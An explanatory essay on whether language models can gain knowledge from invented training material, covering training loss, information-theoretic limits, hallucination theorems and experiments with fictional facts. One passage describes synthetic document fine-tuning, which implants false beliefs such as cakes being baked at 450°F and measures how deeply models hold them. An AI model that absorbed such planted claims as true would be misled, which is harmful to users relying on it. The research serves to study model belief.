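# Can a language model gain new knowledge from invented training material?

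## What invented training material is, and what would count as new knowledge

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. Developers train it on enormous quantities of text, and a good deal of that text is made up, including novels, hoaxes, logic puzzles and writing by other language models. Researchers also add inventions on purpose, such as news reports of events that never happened or encyclopedia entries for animals with nonsense names. All of this is invented training material, meaning text or data whose content a person, a model or a rule made up.

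Can a model trained on invented material gain knowledge that its training data did not contain, and how much of the invention will it treat as true? The first question is easy to muddle, because "the model learned something new from made-up text" can mean quite different things. The model may have worked out what follows within the invention, picked up a skill by practising on it, or reached a truth about the real world, which is much harder.

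### How a model learns from text

*The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how a model takes in a prompt, calculates what is most likely to come next and outputs a continuation. The prompt is the text the user supplies. The calculation depends on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts.

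Most of the adjusting happens in pretraining, the first and largest stage. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it as learning about language and the world by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) over and over in vast amounts of text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program compares this forecast with the token that actually follows. The usual measure of error is

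loss = −log Pr(actual next token | the tokens before it)

Suppose the text reads "Orrenite has a hardness of 6", where orrenite is an invented mineral, and the model gives "6" a probability of 0.25. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 1.39. The program slightly adjusts the parameters to make "6" more likely, and when the probability reaches 0.9, the loss has fallen to about 0.11. The text supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to mark the model's predictions. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, call this self-supervised learning.

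That formula has no term for truth, so a sentence about orrenite produces the same kind of correction as a sentence about quartz. A model can tell the two apart only from the surrounding words and the rest of its training data.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data. The data is often questions with approved answers, but it can also be ordinary documents, in which case the model keeps predicting the next token as before.

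Unlike training, learning from a document in the prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, as Xiao and Zhu explain. The model has the document's exact wording in its input while it answers, but a new conversation starts without it. When a model answers a question about a document from training, it no longer has the text in its input. It has only the small changes that training on the document made to its parameters, mixed in with the changes from every other document.

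Whether facts appear in the prompt or only in training matters a great deal for inference. If the prompt contains both "All troff are glon" and "All glon are yomp", a model can combine them as it reads. If it saw the sentences far apart in training and the prompt contains neither, it has to infer "All troff are yomp" from what it retained, which is called out-of-context inference. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two cases by giving models the same invented facts, either through fine-tuning or by pasting the documents into the prompt, and then asking the same questions. A model that succeeds only with the documents in its prompt can reason about the invented facts, but training on the documents has not yet taught it to do so without them in the prompt.

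### Five kinds of invention

Fiction by human authors is the most familiar kind of invented training material, but fiction is not the same as falsehood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) points out that a physics textbook does not become fiction by containing mistakes, and that a historical novelist who unwittingly invents exactly what happened has still written a novel. No feature of style or syntax reliably marks a text as fiction. For example, the *Washington Post* published Janet Cooke's largely invented "Jimmy's World" as reporting in 1980, and it won a Pulitzer Prize, which Cooke later returned. According to some influential theories, the author's intention makes a text fiction, which is a difficulty for a language model because it has to guess the intention from the text.

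Other documents make a false claim about real things. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses the claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the true figure is 350°F. A model writes articles and textbooks that fit a "universe context", which is several paragraphs describing a world where the claim is true. Fine-tuning on many such documents is called synthetic document fine-tuning, or SDF. Because cakes and ovens exist, the false claim has to compete with whatever the model already learned about them.

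Facts about made-up entities have no such competition, which is why experimenters like them. Because a model might answer a test question from something it had read elsewhere, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) generated documents about made-up people, places and events for *FictionalQA*, in the style of news stories, blog posts and other web text. They also flagged the questions that a strong model could not answer without the documents. If a model trained on the documents can answer those questions, the documents are very probably the reason.

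Rule-made data comes from a formal procedure and contains no claims about the world. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, teaches models an artificial language generated by a grammar, then tests them on that language and on related languages made by changing some of the grammar's rules. A string in such a language can be well formed or badly formed, but it can't be true or false.

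The last kind is real text rewritten by a model, such as an encyclopedia article reworded or turned into questions and answers. The content may be entirely true, with only the wording and any errors invented. Lampinen and colleagues describe two ways of producing such text. In one, they prompt a model to rephrase or reverse a single sentence. In the other, they give it the whole data set and prompt it for inferences that connect one document to the rest. They applied both to their own data sets, most of them made up, but the procedure would work just as well on real articles. It does make new knowledge harder to identify, because if the rewriting model writes down a conclusion it has drawn, a second model that trains on that text and states the same conclusion is only repeating what it read.

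People often call most of this "synthetic data". That term covers any training data that a program or a model produced, whether true, false or neither, so you can't tell from the label whether the content is invented.

### Four grades of newness

What a model gets out of any of this can be new in four increasingly demanding senses:

1. It repeats an invented fact in new words.
2. It states a consequence that no document stated but that holds within the invention.
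3. It applies a skill learned from inventions to real problems.
4. It states a truth about the world that was in no training document.

Orrenite can serve as an example for all four. Suppose a few hundred invented field guides, mining reports and collectors' letters all give orrenite a hardness of 6 on the Mohs scale and a solubility of 40 grams per litre of cold water. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by how well they resist scratching.

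At **grade 1**, the model states a fact from its training documents in new words. Asked how hard orrenite is, it answers that orrenite is one step below quartz, or just "6", in a sentence that none of the documents contains. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call this factual memorization, where the meaning survives a complete change of wording. They distinguish it from verbatim memorization, where the model receives the start of a training passage and reproduces the rest exactly. Rewording a fact shows little novelty, but a model that can't do it is unlikely to reach the next grade.

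**Grade 2** covers consequences within the invention. For example, orrenite would scratch fluorite, because it is harder than fluorite's 4. A 10-gram crystal would dissolve completely in a litre of water, because a quarter of a litre is enough to dissolve it. The fluorite example combines an invented fact with a real one, and it is reasonable to ask what justifies combining them.

On David Lewis's first analysis of truth in fiction, a claim is true in a story, roughly, if it would have been true had someone told the story as known fact. Facts about the real world therefore hold in the story unless the story contradicts them. Conan Doyle never mentions Sherlock Holmes's liver, but Holmes has one in the stories. Nothing determines whether it is of average size. Orrenite likewise has a density but no specific value for it, so a model that gives a figure is adding to the invention rather than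 inferring something from it.

Some inventions leave bigger questions unanswered. Slocum and colleagues give the example of gravity following an inverse cube law, which raises the question of whether the year would be a different length. They write long background descriptions partly to answer such questions in advance. Experimenters who want unambiguous scoring use much simpler inventions. Lampinen and colleagues train a model on sentences like "femp are more dangerous than glon" and ask whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. The model may never have seen the sentence that correctly answers this, and that sentence contains no information about any real animal.

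**Grade 3: a skill that carries over.** The collectors' letters might be full of sums about how much water it takes to dissolve a specimen of orrenite. A model trained on them would get better at dividing a mass by a solubility. If someone then told it that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of table salt and asked how much water 90 grams would need, it could correctly answer a quarter of a litre. The questioner supplied the fact about salt. The model learned only the method from the letters, and the method is sound even though orrenite does not exist. This is close to Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is so. The model may already have been able to divide, so showing that it learned from the letters requires comparing it with the same model trained without them.

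**Grade 4: a new truth about the world.** The model states the hardness of a real mineral, no training document recorded it, and a scratch test confirms it. It is hard to show that a fact was absent from training when the data runs to trillions of words and may contain the fact in another phrasing. The fact doesn't have to be new to humanity. A measurement published after the training data was collected would qualify, even if mineralogists already know it.

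A correct answer can also be luck. A program that keeps guessing numbers from 1 to 10 will eventually hit the right hardness, but nobody would say it knew the answer. The traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief requires more than a correct answer, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) notes that most philosophers now modify that analysis in some way. With a language model, a verifier often separates a finding from a guess. A verifier is anything that checks the output independently of the model, such as a proof checker, the rules of a game, or in this case a specimen and something to scratch it with.

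### Why orrenite says nothing about real minerals

Unlike an invented mineral, orientite exists. In the spring of 1920, D. F. Hewett found a crystallized silicate while examining manganese deposits in Oriente Province, Cuba. He sent specimens to Earl V. Shannon, who determined that it was a hydrous silicate of manganese and calcium. *Orientite, a new hydrous Silicate of Manganese and Calcium from Cuba* (Hewett and Shannon, 1921) reports physical properties including cleavage, hardness and specific gravity. The paper is evidence about orientite because its results depended on the crystals. If they had been softer, a competent test would have given a different hardness.

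Orrenite's 6 depends on nothing of the kind. Its author picked the number, and would have picked the same one whether orientite was as soft as talc or as hard as topaz. Write H for the hardness of the real mineral and T for the whole collection of orrenite texts. If the author chose without regard to H, then for every possible value h

P(H = h | T) = P(H = h)

so reading the texts should not move anyone's estimate at all. Ten thousand more documents make no difference if they all elaborate the same arbitrary choice. Nor does a more capable model, because there is nothing in the text to extract; information theory puts this limit in general form.

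This assumes that the author invented everything, though, and few people do. An author who modelled orrenite on orientite without saying so would include measured values in the invention, and a model might learn something true from them. Lampinen and colleagues similarly built their semantic hierarchy by replacing the words with nonsense, so that dogs became "gruds", but keeping the real-world structure of categories and properties. Anything true that a model learns from such material is there because somebody already knew it.

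The equation does not, however, rule out learning skills from invented material. A model might practise on invented minerals until it is good at estimating hardness from crystal structure, then apply the method to data about a real specimen. It could well get the right answer, but the fact would come from the real data.

Mathematics is the awkward case because a consequence of a formal system's rules is true of that system whether or not anyone has noticed it. A model that derives an unrecorded theorem has therefore reached grades 2 and 4 at once. Deriving consequences from a story about orrenite, however, can't establish the hardness of a real rock.

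### Using a claim and believing it

A model can answer every question about orrenite correctly without treating it as real. Distinguishing correct answers from belief requires a definition of belief that applies to a program. Under the most workable definition, which is behavioural, a model believes a claim to the extent that it tends to answer and act as if the claim were true. This definition leaves open whether the model has inner experience.

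According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, dispositionalists hold that to believe something is, most generally, to be disposed to act as though it is true. Dry salt in a jar is still disposed to dissolve in water, and in the same way a model can have a belief while nobody is asking it anything. Interpretationists count a system as believing something if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has that belief and is rational.

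Smolin and Wilder (2026) turn this into a test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, while leaving open whether the result is "really" belief. They ask a model about each case using 16 prompts, sometimes for a probability and sometimes for a decision or a bet. They infer a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and check how well it predicts the rest.

The standard objection is that behaviour depends on goals as well as beliefs. The encyclopedia's example is a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet about it. Similarly, one answer from a model playing a geologist in a novel is little evidence of what the model believes. Researchers therefore need to test it with many prompts, including some where the claim matters but isn't mentioned. Representationalists would add that belief requires the right kind of internal state.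 Slocum and colleagues partly address this by including the model's internal representations in their measure of "belief depth", along with whether the model uses the claim in related tasks and maintains it when challenged.

People often use a claim without believing it. Philosophers call one version of this acceptance, as when a scientist builds years of work on a theory without thinking it literally true. Similarly, readers say that Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street but would never try to visit him there. A model trained on the orrenite documents will say that a quarter of a litre of water dissolves 10 grams of orrenite, which fits belief and make-believe equally well. A request that never names the mineral might separate the two. If the model is asked to draw up a museum's purchase list of minerals harder than fluorite, including orrenite would suggest that it believes the mineral exists.

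## What theory permits: information, computation and unseen facts

Information theory measures in bits how much knowing one thing, X, helps you predict another, W. This amount is called their mutual information, written I(X;W). One bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. The orrenite texts don't help you predict the hardness of orientite, so the mutual information between the texts and that hardness is zero.

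### The data processing inequality

Suppose that W is whether a certain mine contains gold, X is a geologist's report on the mine, and Y is anything that a person or program makes from the report without consulting another source about the mine. Y could be a summary, a short story or a thousand textbook entries. The data processing inequality is

I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

Y can't contain more information about the gold than the report, X, did. This holds for every way of turning X into Y, including random ones.

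Say that gold is as likely as not, and that the report is right 90% of the time either way. Before anyone reads it, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards the uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

so the report carries about 0.53 bits. No essay written from it alone can carry more, and a careless one carries less. If the writer gets the report's verdict backwards 5% of the time, the essay is right 86% of the time and carries about 0.42 bits. A thousand careful essays still carry 0.53 bits between them, because they are all right or all wrong together. A reader who took them for a thousand independent witnesses would be almost certain of a verdict that is wrong one time in ten.

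The proof is short. There are two ways to add up what X and Y jointly tell you about W, depending on which you read first:

I(X;W) + I(Y;W | X) = I(Y;W) + I(X;W | Y)

The vertical bar means "once you know". Y comes from X alone, so once you know X, Y adds no information about W, and the second term is zero. I(Y;W) therefore equals I(X;W) minus a quantity that can't be negative.

If a language model writes the essays and was trained on other text about the mine, X has to include that model's training data as well as the report. The essays could then teach a second model something that the report did not contain.

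### Open and closed pipelines

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) calls a training pipeline information-closed when nothing enters it from outside. For example, a model might repeatedly write text and train on it. The inequality implies that no round can increase the model's information about W. Limited samples and imperfect training usually reduce that information, which is one explanation of model collapse, the decline in variety and accuracy when models train repeatedly on model output.

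Li and colleagues saw something similar when they repeatedly trained a model on its own earlier judgements. The model judged whether replies met a user's requirements, which it had to guess from the conversation. Although the replies stayed the same, the model accepted fewer of them after each round of training and eventually rejected nearly all.

A pipeline is information-open if an outside signal S influences the training and

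I(S;W | X) > 0

which means that S tells you something about W that X did not. The limit on what the model can know then rises to I(X;W) + I(S;W | X). For the mine, S might be a second geologist who is also right 90% of the time and whose mistakes are independent of the first one's. The two reports together carry about 0.74 bits, so the second adds 0.21. Drilling a hole would settle the matter.

In practice, the signal often works as a filter. A model generates many answers, a verifier rejects the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest. Li and colleagues point out that random sampling adds no information about W by itself, but it gives the verifier a variety of answers to choose from. They also think the signal must stay independent of the model, because a verifier that keeps adapting to the model's output eventually stops being an outside source.

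Openness raises the limit on possible improvement but doesn't guarantee any. One of their main examples, the proof checker, also exposes a problem with this measure. A proof checker only applies the rules of a formal system, so if the training data already states the axioms and rules, the verdict on any given proof follows from the data, and I(S;W | X) is zero. The measure therefore wrongly implies that a model trained on the axioms and rules could learn nothing from a proof checker.

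### What changes when computing power is limited

Mutual information measures what a reader could learn if it instantly worked out every consequence of what it read. Such a reader would know the best move in every chess position from the rules alone, so it would have nothing left to learn about chess. Real models and people, however, have to compute these consequences. AlphaZero started from the rules and became a superhuman player by playing against itself.

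Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a way to measure information for a reader with limited computing power. Imagine compressing a data set X into a file with two parts. One part is a program P that assigns probabilities to possible data. The other is whatever you need to recover the actual data, given those probabilities. The average length of the whole file in bits is

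|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program and E means the average. The second term is the same kind of loss that pretraining reduces, but with logarithms to base 2. Now allow only programs that finish within a fixed time, and pick the one that makes the total smallest. The length of that program is the **epiplexity** of the data. The second term is its **time-bounded entropy**. Roughly, epiplexity is how much structure a reader with that much computing power can find, and time-bounded entropy is how much still looks random.

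A long series of coin flips has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the program that describes it, "heads or tails, fifty-fifty", is very short. The sequence 010101… is low in both. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no feasible calculation can distinguish from coin flips. In Shannon's original theory, the string contains no more information than the seed, but Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy is nearly its full length. So a fixed program can create information for a reader with limited computing power, although in this case the information is only noise.

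Whether computation can also create useful structure is more of an experimental question. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that epiplexity can grow without limit as data sets get larger. But the growth they guarantee is only logarithmic, far less than they measure in natural data.

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The loss starts high, falls as the network picks up regularities, and then levels off. The area between the loss curve and its final level is an estimate of how much structure the network absorbed. If the losses on four successive batches were 900, 600, 500 and 500 bits, the estimate would be 400 + 100 = 500 bits. The area is small for pure noise, because the loss never falls, and for a trivial pattern, because the loss falls at once. It is large when the loss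 keeps falling for a long time. The researchers vary the network's size and the length of training to find the shortest total description for a given amount of computing.

The area method is a rule of thumb and doesn't give a guaranteed bound. A more rigorous version trains a "student" network on samples from a "teacher" network and adds up the differences between their predictions at each step. This usually takes two to ten times as long. The area method tends to give figures several times higher, but the two methods mostly agree on which of several similar data sets has more structure. The figures are better for comparing data sets than for quoting on their own.

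One such comparison used elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells, each either 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Only 256 such rules exist. The researchers trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps, using 100 million tokens of data for each rule.

| Rule | Pattern | Training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
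|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Repeats regularly | Loss levelled off quickly | Low | Low |
| 30 | Looks random | No progress | High | Low |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Loss kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computing to run, but only rule 54 gave the models much to learn. This is good evidence that data from a trivial program can contain a lot of learnable structure, and equally good evidence that the amount depends mostly on which program is chosen.

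High epiplexity doesn't mean deep truth, however. In another experiment with rule 54, some models wrote out the intermediate rows before answering. With enough computing power, these models suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped, probably because they had learned to apply the short rule step by step. Models with less computing power needed a larger collection of shortcuts.

Finzi and colleagues state that higher epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task, because it measures the amount of structure regardless of what the structure is about. A description of an elaborate fantasy world could score highly, for example. The researchers trained models on chess games with the final position written either before or after the moves. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict and raised the epiplexity. After fine-tuning, the models that had seen the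 position first were much better than the others at judging which side was ahead, but only about as good at solving chess puzzles.

### Facts to derive and facts to observe

Because a model has limited computing power, it can still learn by working out what its data already implies. More computing doesn't help when the data implies nothing about the fact in question. For example, the orrenite texts imply nothing about the hardness of orientite.

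This suggests a distinction between facts that a model can derive and facts that someone has to observe. The rules of mathematics and chess determine the answers to questions about theorems and strategy, so finding them only takes more computation. Someone has to observe what a mine contains if more than one answer fits all the data, because further computation can't show which is correct.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, make a similar distinction between systematic and arbitrary facts. One of their arbitrary facts is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. They also ask why a model may produce the inequality 17 < 124398 but not the title of a non-existent book, if nobody has written either down. The inequality follows from the rules of arithmetic, but the title is real only if somebody wrote the book.

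Many scientific facts are in between. A mineral's hardness depends on its composition and crystal structure, so a model that knew both, and enough physics, could in principle calculate it. But people first had to observe the physics and the composition, and no practical calculation would reveal that the mineral occurs in Oriente Province. Whether a model can work out a fact therefore depends on what it has already read and how much it can compute.

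### Estimating what the data leaves out

Even when a model can't derive the missing facts, statistics can estimate how many there are. Suppose a collector's log records 20 finds: 7 of quartz, 5 of calcite, 3 of pyrite, 2 of fluorite, and 1 each of topaz, beryl and orientite. How likely is the next find to be a mineral that isn't in the log?

The probability that the next find is a new mineral is called the missing mass. The Good–Turing method estimates it by dividing the number of minerals that appear exactly once by the number of finds, which here gives 3/20, or 15%. This works because if you remove each find from the log in turn, the removed mineral is missing from the other nineteen finds in three of the twenty cases, so it would have been new to someone who had seen only those nineteen.

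Twenty finds are too few for a very accurate estimate. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of finds, so with a million finds the estimate would usually be within a percentage point of the true value. But even an accurate estimate gives no information about which minerals are missing.

### Why a well-calibrated model makes things up

A language model trained to imitate the log should name an unlisted mineral about 15% of the time, to match how often new ones turn up. If the model can't tell real unlisted minerals from fake ones, and plausible fake names far outnumber real ones, nearly all the unlisted minerals it names will be fake, like orrenite.

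Kalai and Vempala turn this into a theorem. They assume an unusually favourable world, in which the training documents are independent samples from a fixed source, contain no errors and state at most one fact each. They also assume that false statements far outnumber true ones. Their most important assumption is regularity: given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and has the same expected frequency in the source. Then, with at least 99% probability,

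hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300 × (true statements ÷ false statements) − 7/√n

M is the share of training facts that appear exactly once (monofacts), and C measures miscalibration. A model is calibrated here if the statements it produces with a given probability have, on average, that same frequency in the source. With a million documents, M = 20%, C = 2% and a million falsehoods for every truth, the model must hallucinate at least 17% of the time.

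The title of *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) is stronger than its result. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model makes no errors if it always answers "I don't know" or only repeats error-free training text. Neither kind of model predicts text well, which is what pretraining rewards. The 2025 paper also extends the analysis to models that answer prompts and can decline to answer. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear just once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can reduce hallucination by making the model less calibrated. The 2024 theorem also gives no reason to expect hallucinations about facts that typically appear many times, such as the titles of published books.

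Here a statement is "true", or a fact, if the source of the training data could produce it, and a hallucination otherwise. If the source were the collected orrenite literature, "orrenite has a hardness of 6" would be a fact and a correct statement about orientite would be a hallucination. The theorem is therefore about faithfulness to a source, which may itself be fiction.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model that gives any probability to unseen statements almost certainly gives some to false ones, even if it isn't calibrated. Under regularity, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If there are U unseen statements and at most K facts, then any unseen statement the model might produce has at most a K/U chance of being true, which is tiny.

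I think this shows how heavily the result depends on the regularity assumption. Under that assumption, the model has no reason to prefer one unseen statement to another, which rules out inference from the start. But a model that has read "femp are more dangerous than glon" has a strong reason to prefer "glon are less dangerous than femp" to its opposite, even if it has seen neither.

Das and Srivastava tested whether the link holds when their assumptions fail. They trained very simple models, which choose each word based on up to six preceding words, on 2,350 customer reviews. The more often a model produced something new, the more often people and other language models judged that the result couldn't be a review. But models this simple can hardly infer anything, so the experiment doesn't test the most important case, models that can infer more. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on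 a model's output could reduce hallucination while the model keeps producing new statements.

### Discovery and hallucination

A discovery is also an unseen statement. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) note that Kalai and Vempala's assumptions make discovery practically impossible, and change those assumptions to allow it.

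They still assume that the training data contains no errors, that each document states a single fact, and that the large majority of statements are false. But they divide all statements into three groups: those the model has seen, a "frontier" of promising candidates, and a vast remainder where regularity still holds. Given the training data, each frontier candidate is true with probability between α and β, both of which are above 0 and below 1.

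Let γ be the average probability that the model's frontier proposals are true, counting each in proportion to how often the model makes it. The expected ratio of discoveries to frontier hallucinations is then

γ / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.5, the model makes one discovery for each hallucination, and if γ is 0.9, it makes nine. Since γ can't exceed β, which is less than 1, discovery always comes with some hallucination.

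The paper also links the amount of discovery to the monofact share M. This takes one more technical condition: when calibration averages over a group of statements, the group can't mix frontier candidates with statements the model has seen. Leaving out small terms for sample size and the rarity of truth, the limits are

α(1 − r)(M − C) ≤ expected share of discoveries ≤ β(M + C)

where C is again miscalibration and r is the fraction of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. With M = 0.2, C = 0, α = 0.3, β = 0.6 and r = 0.5, discoveries would make up between 3% and 12% of the output. The reasoning is that many facts seen only once are a sign that many more remain unseen.

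The arithmetic behind the argument that discovery and hallucination can't be fully separated is correct. If no candidate is more than 60% likely to be true, no way of choosing among them will be right more than 60% of the time on average. But this follows almost immediately from assuming that β is below 1, so the main question is when that assumption holds.

The result from Uzunoglu and colleagues doesn't cover facts that a model can derive with certainty, such as mathematical theorems. A theorem that follows from axioms in the training data is certain given that data, even if nobody has ever stated it, so it is too probable for the frontier. Uzunoglu and colleagues treat near-certain statements as "obvious" and group them with what the model has already seen, though "obvious" is a poor description of a theorem that might take a century to prove.

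The assumption is much more reasonable for facts that need observation, but only until somebody tests the model's proposals. Suppose half of the proposals are true, and a laboratory test passes every true one and 1% of the false ones. The proposals that pass will include a hundred true ones for each false one. The model guesses no better than before, but the model and laboratory together separate discoveries from errors very well. This pipeline is information-open because the test adds information that wasn't in the training data.

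How the model presents its guesses also matters. The theorem counts every false proposal as a hallucination, but people usually use the word to mean a false statement presented as fact. If a chemist lists ten compounds worth testing and only one works, the chemist hasn't made nine false claims.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested their theory on two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In one task, a model received a set of chemical elements, some target properties and a crystal structure with the atoms' identities removed, and had to name the exact material. The training examples came from a November 2024 snapshot of the Materials Project database, and the test materials first appeared in the September 2025 snapshot. The researchers varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements occurred only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, one model's success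 rate within sixteen attempts rose from 21.3% to 27.8%. A second task, predicting edits to DNA sequences, showed the same trend.

The trend also appeared when they held the number of different element combinations constant, so variety alone doesn't explain it. Training the model on the same examples three or five times made calibration worse at high monofact shares, and the trend disappeared. Both results fit the theory.

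The experiment matches the theory less closely than it appears to, though. The theorem concerns individual facts that appear once, while the experiment counted combinations of elements, and several materials can share a combination. The models had also learned plenty of chemistry in pretraining, which the monofact share leaves out. That is probably one reason they succeeded 21.3% of the time even when the share was zero. The prompt also helped. In a separate test at the highest monofact share, giving the model only the list of elements cut its success rate from 27.8% to 13.9%.

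The relation between discovery and hallucination depended on the test. With unseen materials from the same 2024 snapshot as the training data, both increased together, as the theory predicts. With the newer materials, discoveries increased while hallucinations decreased. In that test, 98% to 99% of the model's output was already unseen at every monofact share, so the unseen portion could increase only slightly. The researchers explain that their theorem applies only to the distribution that produced the training data, and the newer materials contain a noticeably different mix of elements. This explanation is fair, but it places their main test of discovery outside the theorem. The result also shows that better training data can improve the ratio of true proposals to false ones, even without a verifier.

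## Experiments with made-up facts: learning them and combining them

Invented facts let experimenters rule out that a model read the answer somewhere else. Searching the training data can't rule this out for real facts, because a quiz question about Abraham Lincoln's birthplace might appear there in French or in broken English, where a search could miss it. The problem is worse for questions that combine facts, since some web page may already have combined them. Experimenters also know how often the model read each invented fact, in what wording, and next to which other facts.

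### A hundred thousand invented biographies

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) wrote a program that generated 100,000 fictional people. It randomly selected each person's birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer, and the employer determined the city of work. It then generated a six-sentence biography for each person, picking each sentence from about 50 templates. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied Communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park.

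The researchers trained small models from scratch on everyone's biographies. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them with the same kinds of questions about the other half. Fine-tuning teaches the model the question format, but the answers about the second half can come only from the biographies. The results below are for a model with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

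| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the second half |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a different order | 96.6% |

When the training data had only one biography per person, the model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but could answer almost no questions about them. The same was true of a model with 682 million parameters that was trained on the biographies 1,350 times.

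To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read each attribute off the model's internal state at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only 2% of the time until it reached the word just before the employer's name. The model had in effect learned that someone born on October 2, 1996 who studied Communications at MIT works for Meta. When a question gives only Anya's name, most of those cues are missing. With five varied biographies per person, the classifier identified all six attributes almost perfectly as soon as the name had appeared. This explanation also fits the birth date, which always came straight after the name and was the only attribute that the model trained on single biographies could often recall (33% of the time).

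Including several differently worded biographies of some people also improved the model's answers about people who had only one biography. When the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, instead of saving them for fine-tuning, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6% even with one biography per person. So not every fact has to be repeated in different words, but something in the training has to lead the model to link facts to names.

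All of this is grade 1, because the biographies state every answer, but it explains why later experimenters rewrite each invented fact many times.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, adapted the biographies to study how recall develops during training. Their model had 44 million parameters, and they tested it on wordings that it had not seen for the person in question. It first learned the general statistics, such as how common each university is. Then it stopped improving, at the level of an ideal guesser who knows those statistics but nothing about any individual. Only after this plateau did it start to learn who had studied where. With N people, the plateau ended after roughly

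0.43 × N^0.81 training steps

so doubling the number of people made it last about 1.75 times as long.

During the plateau, the model was developing attention patterns, which determine how much each earlier word contributes to a prediction. These patterns increasingly connected a person's attributes to the person's name. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared.

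Zucchet and colleagues also found two problems that matter for experiments that add facts by fine-tuning. As soon as the model learned about individuals, it began making overconfident predictions about people it had never read about. Fine-tuning on new people also quickly damaged what it knew about the old ones. A fine-tuned model may therefore fail a test because of this damage, not because the new facts are difficult.

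For *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), researchers took partly trained language models and continued their pretraining, inserting passages about fictional but realistic entities. They tracked the log probability that the models gave to the invented facts. The log probability kept rising for several steps after each passage, because the training program carries part of every adjustment over into the next ones. The researchers measured forgetting by the share of the peak gain that remained after further training. If the log probability rises from −4 to −2 and then falls to −3, the model has retained half of the gain.

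### FictionalQA and the problem of style

The documents in FictionalQA look much more like web text than template biographies do. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o at every stage of building the dataset. The model wrote 100 short premises, with instructions to avoid science fiction, and expanded each one into a fact sheet of people, places, dates and causes. It then turned each fact sheet into 15 documents: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts. It also wrote five questions per document, for a total of 7,500. Removing duplicates and questions that GPT-4o could answer without the document left 3,036.

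The researchers trained open-weight models on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text, then gave them the questions as multiple choice with four options. In the most informative version, they left out every document about a third of the events. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters:

| Questions about | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
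| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% |
| Events left out of training | 30.5% | 43.4% |

The model improved by 13.4 percentage points on events it had read about and by 12.9 points on events it had not. Training on web text alone produced no such improvement, so the invented documents caused the gain, but their facts can explain very little of it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues warn that the model may rely on the general character of the fictional data, including its style.

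A model could answer some questions about events left out of training by ruling out options that don't fit. For example, one question asks who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper" phenomenon, and the options are "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright". Only "Thomas Bright" is a person, so a reader who has never heard of the phenomenon can pick the right answer. The model got this question wrong before training and right afterwards.

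"Western and Eastern" was an option in nearly a third of the questions, and part of the improvement was an artefact of the model no longer choosing it. Even without the questions where the model switched away from that option, it learned to answer 21% of the questions it had initially missed about trained events and 19% of those about the other events.

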